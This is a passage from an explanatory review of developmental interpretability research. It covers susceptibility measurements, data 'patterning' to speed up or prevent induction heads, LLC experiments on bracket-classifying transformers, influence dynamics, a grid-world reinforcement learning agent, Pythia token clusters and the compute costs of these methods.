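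Wang and Murfet also summarise *Embryology of a Language Model*, an earlier study from their group that followed the same two-layer model during training. The heads' responses start out undifferentiated and become more specialised. As the induction circuit forms, the second principal component, which is the second-largest pattern of variation across tokens and heads, explains a growing share of the variance. This component separates induction patterns from other tokens and explains 2.24 per cent of the variance in the finished model.

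### Speeding up or preventing induction heads

Wang and Murfet turn this measurement around. Let dh be a list of small changes to the importance of each training token, and dμ the resulting changes in the heads' average excess losses. Apart from a constant factor,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh$$

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To reach a chosen dμ, one solves for dh. There are far more tokens than heads, so many solutions exist, and Wang and Murfet take the smallest:

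$$dh_{\mathrm{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\mathrm{target}}$$

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that gives this smallest solution. If the target lies along one principal component of χ, this solution reweights each token according to how strongly it loads on that component. The method is called patterning.

For the induction circuit, they used the following procedure:

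1. Take the original trained model and measure all sixteen heads' susceptibilities for every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text.
2. Calculate each token's score on the second principal component. Induction patterns have strongly negative scores.
3. Multiply the training loss by a chosen factor for tokens that score below −2, leave it unchanged for tokens that score above 0, and interpolate in between.
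4. Train new models on this text for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating it several times.

They trained four models for each of four factors.

| Factor for strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Share of variance on the second component (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 (no change) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier and have stronger prefix matching | 2.88% |
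| 4 | Form earlier and have stronger prefix matching, often three heads | 2.16% |

With a factor of 0, the susceptibilities for induction patterns were also about ten times smaller than normal. The models with a factor of 1 were given the same repeated text, so repetition alone can't explain the differences. The outcome measures are independent of the susceptibilities, because prefix-matching and previous-token scores depend only on where heads attend. The last column measures the circuit's strength less well, since the models with the most induction heads have a smaller share than the unchanged ones.

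The experiment shows that these tokens influence whether and when the circuit forms. It is weak evidence for the theory behind the method, because almost any theory predicts that a network won't build induction heads if it gets no reward for predicting induction patterns. The four conditions don't include a comparison with a simple rule that reweights every repeated pair of tokens, which would test the method's value directly. They also lack another useful control, reweighting an equally large random set of tokens.

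The intervention also affects more than induction. The second component contrasts induction patterns with word endings, and the models trained with a factor of 0 also responded differently to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Among the models Wang and Murfet compared, the one with unchanged weighting had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so forming more induction heads, or forming them earlier, did not make the model better overall.

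This experiment involves the LLC only indirectly. Wang and Murfet target a pattern in the heads' responses and check the result with attention scores. They don't vary a head's LLC while holding its other properties fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that a change in complexity makes an induction head form.

### Choosing between two ways of checking brackets

A second experiment targets the LLC explicitly. Small transformers read sequences of up to 40 brackets and decide whether they are correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two algorithms therefore classify the training data perfectly:

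- Nested checks that no bracket closes before one has opened, and that every bracket closes in the end.
- Equal-Count checks only that the two kinds of bracket are equally common.

Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which algorithm a network has learned. It is near 1 for Nested, which rejects them, and near 0 for Equal-Count, which accepts them.

Because both algorithms fit the training data, the free energy trade-off favours whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet tried to shift the choice by adding sequences that would raise one algorithm's LLC more than the other's. They measured whole-model susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 existing networks. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count, looking for sequences whose susceptibilities differed greatly between the two groups.

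Two types of incorrect sequence were recognisable. An "almost nested" sequence is correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. An "almost equal" sequence has two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for at least as many steps as opening brackets outnumber closing ones. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each type, replaced other incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

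| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | Rises for Nested | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | Rises for Equal-Count | Falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The almost nested sequences had a very large effect, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet had predicted the change in the LLC and the direction of the shift. In the other dataset, the networks moved towards Nested as intended, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell when it should have risen. The gap between the LLCs still moved in favour of Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method failed here because it assumes tiny changes to the data, but they replaced a large part of the incorrect examples.

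The results fit the idea that networks prefer the algorithm with the lower LLC, but they may have a simpler explanation in the sequences used. In both types, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by only two, so counting should be about equally hard. The nesting error is harder to detect in an almost nested sequence, which goes wrong only in its last two brackets, than in an almost equal sequence, which can be wrong for much of its length. A network that learns whichever clue is easier to use would shift in the same directions. Wang and Murfet give a similar explanation for the unexpected result, saying that the sequences were "easy for Nested".

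Complexity and difficulty therefore remain confounded. One could separate them by making many altered datasets and testing whether the LLC gap predicts the networks' choices better than a direct measure of difficulty, such as how quickly partly trained networks learn the new sequences. A dataset with repeated copies of randomly chosen incorrect sequences would be a useful control, because both existing altered datasets contain duplicates. The numbers for the almost equal data also don't balance. Four copies of 19,000 sequences make 76,000, but Wang and Murfet report removing only 67,100.

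The free energy formula also predicts a more consistent choice of algorithm than the original networks made. Ignoring the bounded terms, if two solutions have the same loss and their LLCs differ by 1, the odds favor the one with the lower LLC by a factor of n, the number of training sequences. With 200,000 sequences, the odds would be 200,000 to 1. Unless the two LLCs are almost equal, a Bayesian learner should nearly always choose the same algorithm. The networks trained on the original data split between the two, so their starting weights and the order of the data probably matter as well.

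### Following single examples through training

Patterning as tested here fixes the weight of each token before training begins. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* asks when a given example matters. It uses the Bayesian influence function, which has the same form as a susceptibility but measures the effect of one example on another instead of on a head:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=-\mathrm{Cov}[\ell_i,\ell_j]$$

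The two losses vary together under the posterior if learning one example helps with the other, so a negative value means that example i helps with example j.

Classical influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist when the loss has flat directions. The covariance avoids this problem and has a value at any checkpoint. It can also change during training. Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions, with a share π on one and 1 − π on the other. The covariance then includes the term

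$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu_i\,\Delta\mu_j$$

where Δμ is the difference between an example's average losses under the two solutions. If both differences are 2 nats, this term is 1 when the posterior is evenly split and 0.36 when 90 per cent of it is on one side. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions disagree, and it can change sign.

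The paper tests this in a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it learns the first distinction, the example "dog" helps it learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, while it separates mammals from birds, "dog" makes "sparrow" harder to learn. The peaks in influence match the times when the network begins to learn a new distinction.

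Two retraining experiments support this result. Leaving one example out of the whole run changed the losses on the others in a pattern similar to the estimated influence. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when its influence was at its peak. This second experiment is good evidence that the timing is causal in the toy network, because it changes the data only during that period.

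For language models, the paper reports that the influence of tokens such as brackets and induction patterns changes abruptly at known developmental transitions. This is another match in timing, and it concerns tokens rather than attention heads. The theoretical argument for peaks also applies only partly, because it assumes a posterior that covers both solutions, while the sampler stays close to one checkpoint and may never reach the other solution.

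Researchers could also test the analogy with critical periods on a single attention head by removing data at different times. For example, they could remove code from the language model's training text while the GitHub curve for head 1:6 is rising, and in another run remove it for equally long after the peak. If the analogy holds, the early removal should weaken the head's later preference for code more than the late removal does.

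### An agent in a grid world

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with the regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the agent's expected reward. The paper proves a version of the free energy formula for this setting, under conditions that hold if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It predicts that training will move in jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

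The test uses an agent that moves through an 11 × 11 grid in search of cheese. The cheese is most often in the top-left corner. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers, which process the grid as an image, followed by a simple feedforward network. Because there are only 14,520 possible states, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and identify each stage from the agent's behaviour without using the LLC.

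| Phase | What the agent does | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The averages come from 25 independently trained networks. In each phase the regret stays roughly constant, and at each transition it drops while the LLC rises sharply. The theory predicted this direction in advance, but it does not predict when a particular run will change phase. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. With other settings, some runs went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, so the regular sequence shouldn't be taken as typical.

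In the second half of phase 3, the estimated LLC declines in every run although the agent's behaviour barely changes. The paper attributes the decline to simpler representations of the same policy. The one-headed sorting model's LLC also fell after it had learned to sort perfectly.

All these estimates describe the whole network. The paper proposes measuring individual layers in future work, which could show whether the late decline is concentrated in one part. For now, the reinforcement learning results support using the LLC to follow stages in a different kind of system, but they provide no evidence about components.

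### Larger language models

Susceptibilities are the main way component measurements have been extended to larger transformers. *Towards Spectroscopy* applies them to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. Unlike the two-layer model, Pythia has MLP layers, but the measured components are still attention heads. The researchers took 60,000 tokens with their contexts from each of 13 parts of the Pile and calculated every head's response to each of the 780,000 tokens.

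They then linked each token to those with the most similar responses and searched the resulting network for clusters with many internal links and few external ones. They found 510 clusters that they could interpret. Some contain one token in one role. For instance, an asterisk used for multiplication falls into different clusters from one used for emphasis. Others contain different tokens with a common function, such as words that begin a sentence.

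The explanation builds on Chen and Murfet's decomposition of a text distribution into modes, or component patterns. A token's susceptibility is a sum of the model's responses to these modes, each weighted by how much the mode explains why the token follows its context. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore produce similar responses. Researchers can't check this directly for ordinary text, because calculating the modes requires the text's full probability distribution.

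Half of the clusters match features from sparse autoencoders, a separate method for finding patterns in a network's activations. The autoencoders were for Pythia-70M, a larger model, so a missing match could come from a difference in either the methods or the models. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are probably not peculiar to the smallest model.

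These results about groups of tokens show that heads respond in similar ways to tokens with similar roles, but they don't show what role each head has or how its complexity changes during training. The table compares what researchers have measured in the main systems.

| System | Size | Measurement | Part measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model | 3.36 million parameters | LLC and susceptibilities | Individual heads and whole model |
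| Regression transformer with MLP layers | 51,717 parameters | LLC | Whole model |
| Bracket classifiers | 2 or 3 layers | LLC and susceptibilities | Whole model |
| Grid-world agent | 15 convolutional layers | LLC | Whole model |
| Pythia, full cluster search | 14 million parameters | Susceptibilities | Individual heads |
| Pythia, test of the same clusters | Up to 1.4 billion parameters | Susceptibilities | Individual heads |
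| Pythia, compression experiments | 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters | LLC | Whole model |

Barez and colleagues say that researchers have so far demonstrated refined LLCs only on toy models. Their account of the method relies on Wang and colleagues' paper alone. The follow-up work on the same sixteen heads is not an independent replication either. Baker and colleagues all work at Timaeus, as does everyone who wrote *Patterning*. These studies add evidence from new training runs, but they share researchers and methods with the original work.

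### What limits the scale

Wang and Murfet count computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on one sample.

| Task for the two-layer model | Forward passes | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 15 million | 1 |
| Measure susceptibilities at one checkpoint for a map of tokens | 40 million | About 3 times |
| Measure enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment | 7.7 billion | About 500 times |

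They argue that the method takes less computation relative to training as models grow. The computation needed for training increases with roughly the square of model size, because larger models also need more text. The computation needed to measure a fixed number of tokens and heads at one checkpoint increases only in proportion to model size. For a model 100 times larger, training would take 10,000 times as much computation and the measurement 100 times as much. The measurement would then take about 3 per cent as much computation as training. Larger models have more heads, but Wang and Murfet found that they could omit many of them and still get similar results.

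This argument does not extend as easily to patterning, which needs a susceptibility for each training token it reweights. If the number of those tokens grows with the model, the compute needed for the measurement also grows with the square of model size and remains hundreds of times that of training. Wang and Murfet hope to avoid this by training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or by adjusting the data only during short critical periods. The second option requires predicting when those periods will occur, and LLC research has not yet demonstrated that kind of prediction.
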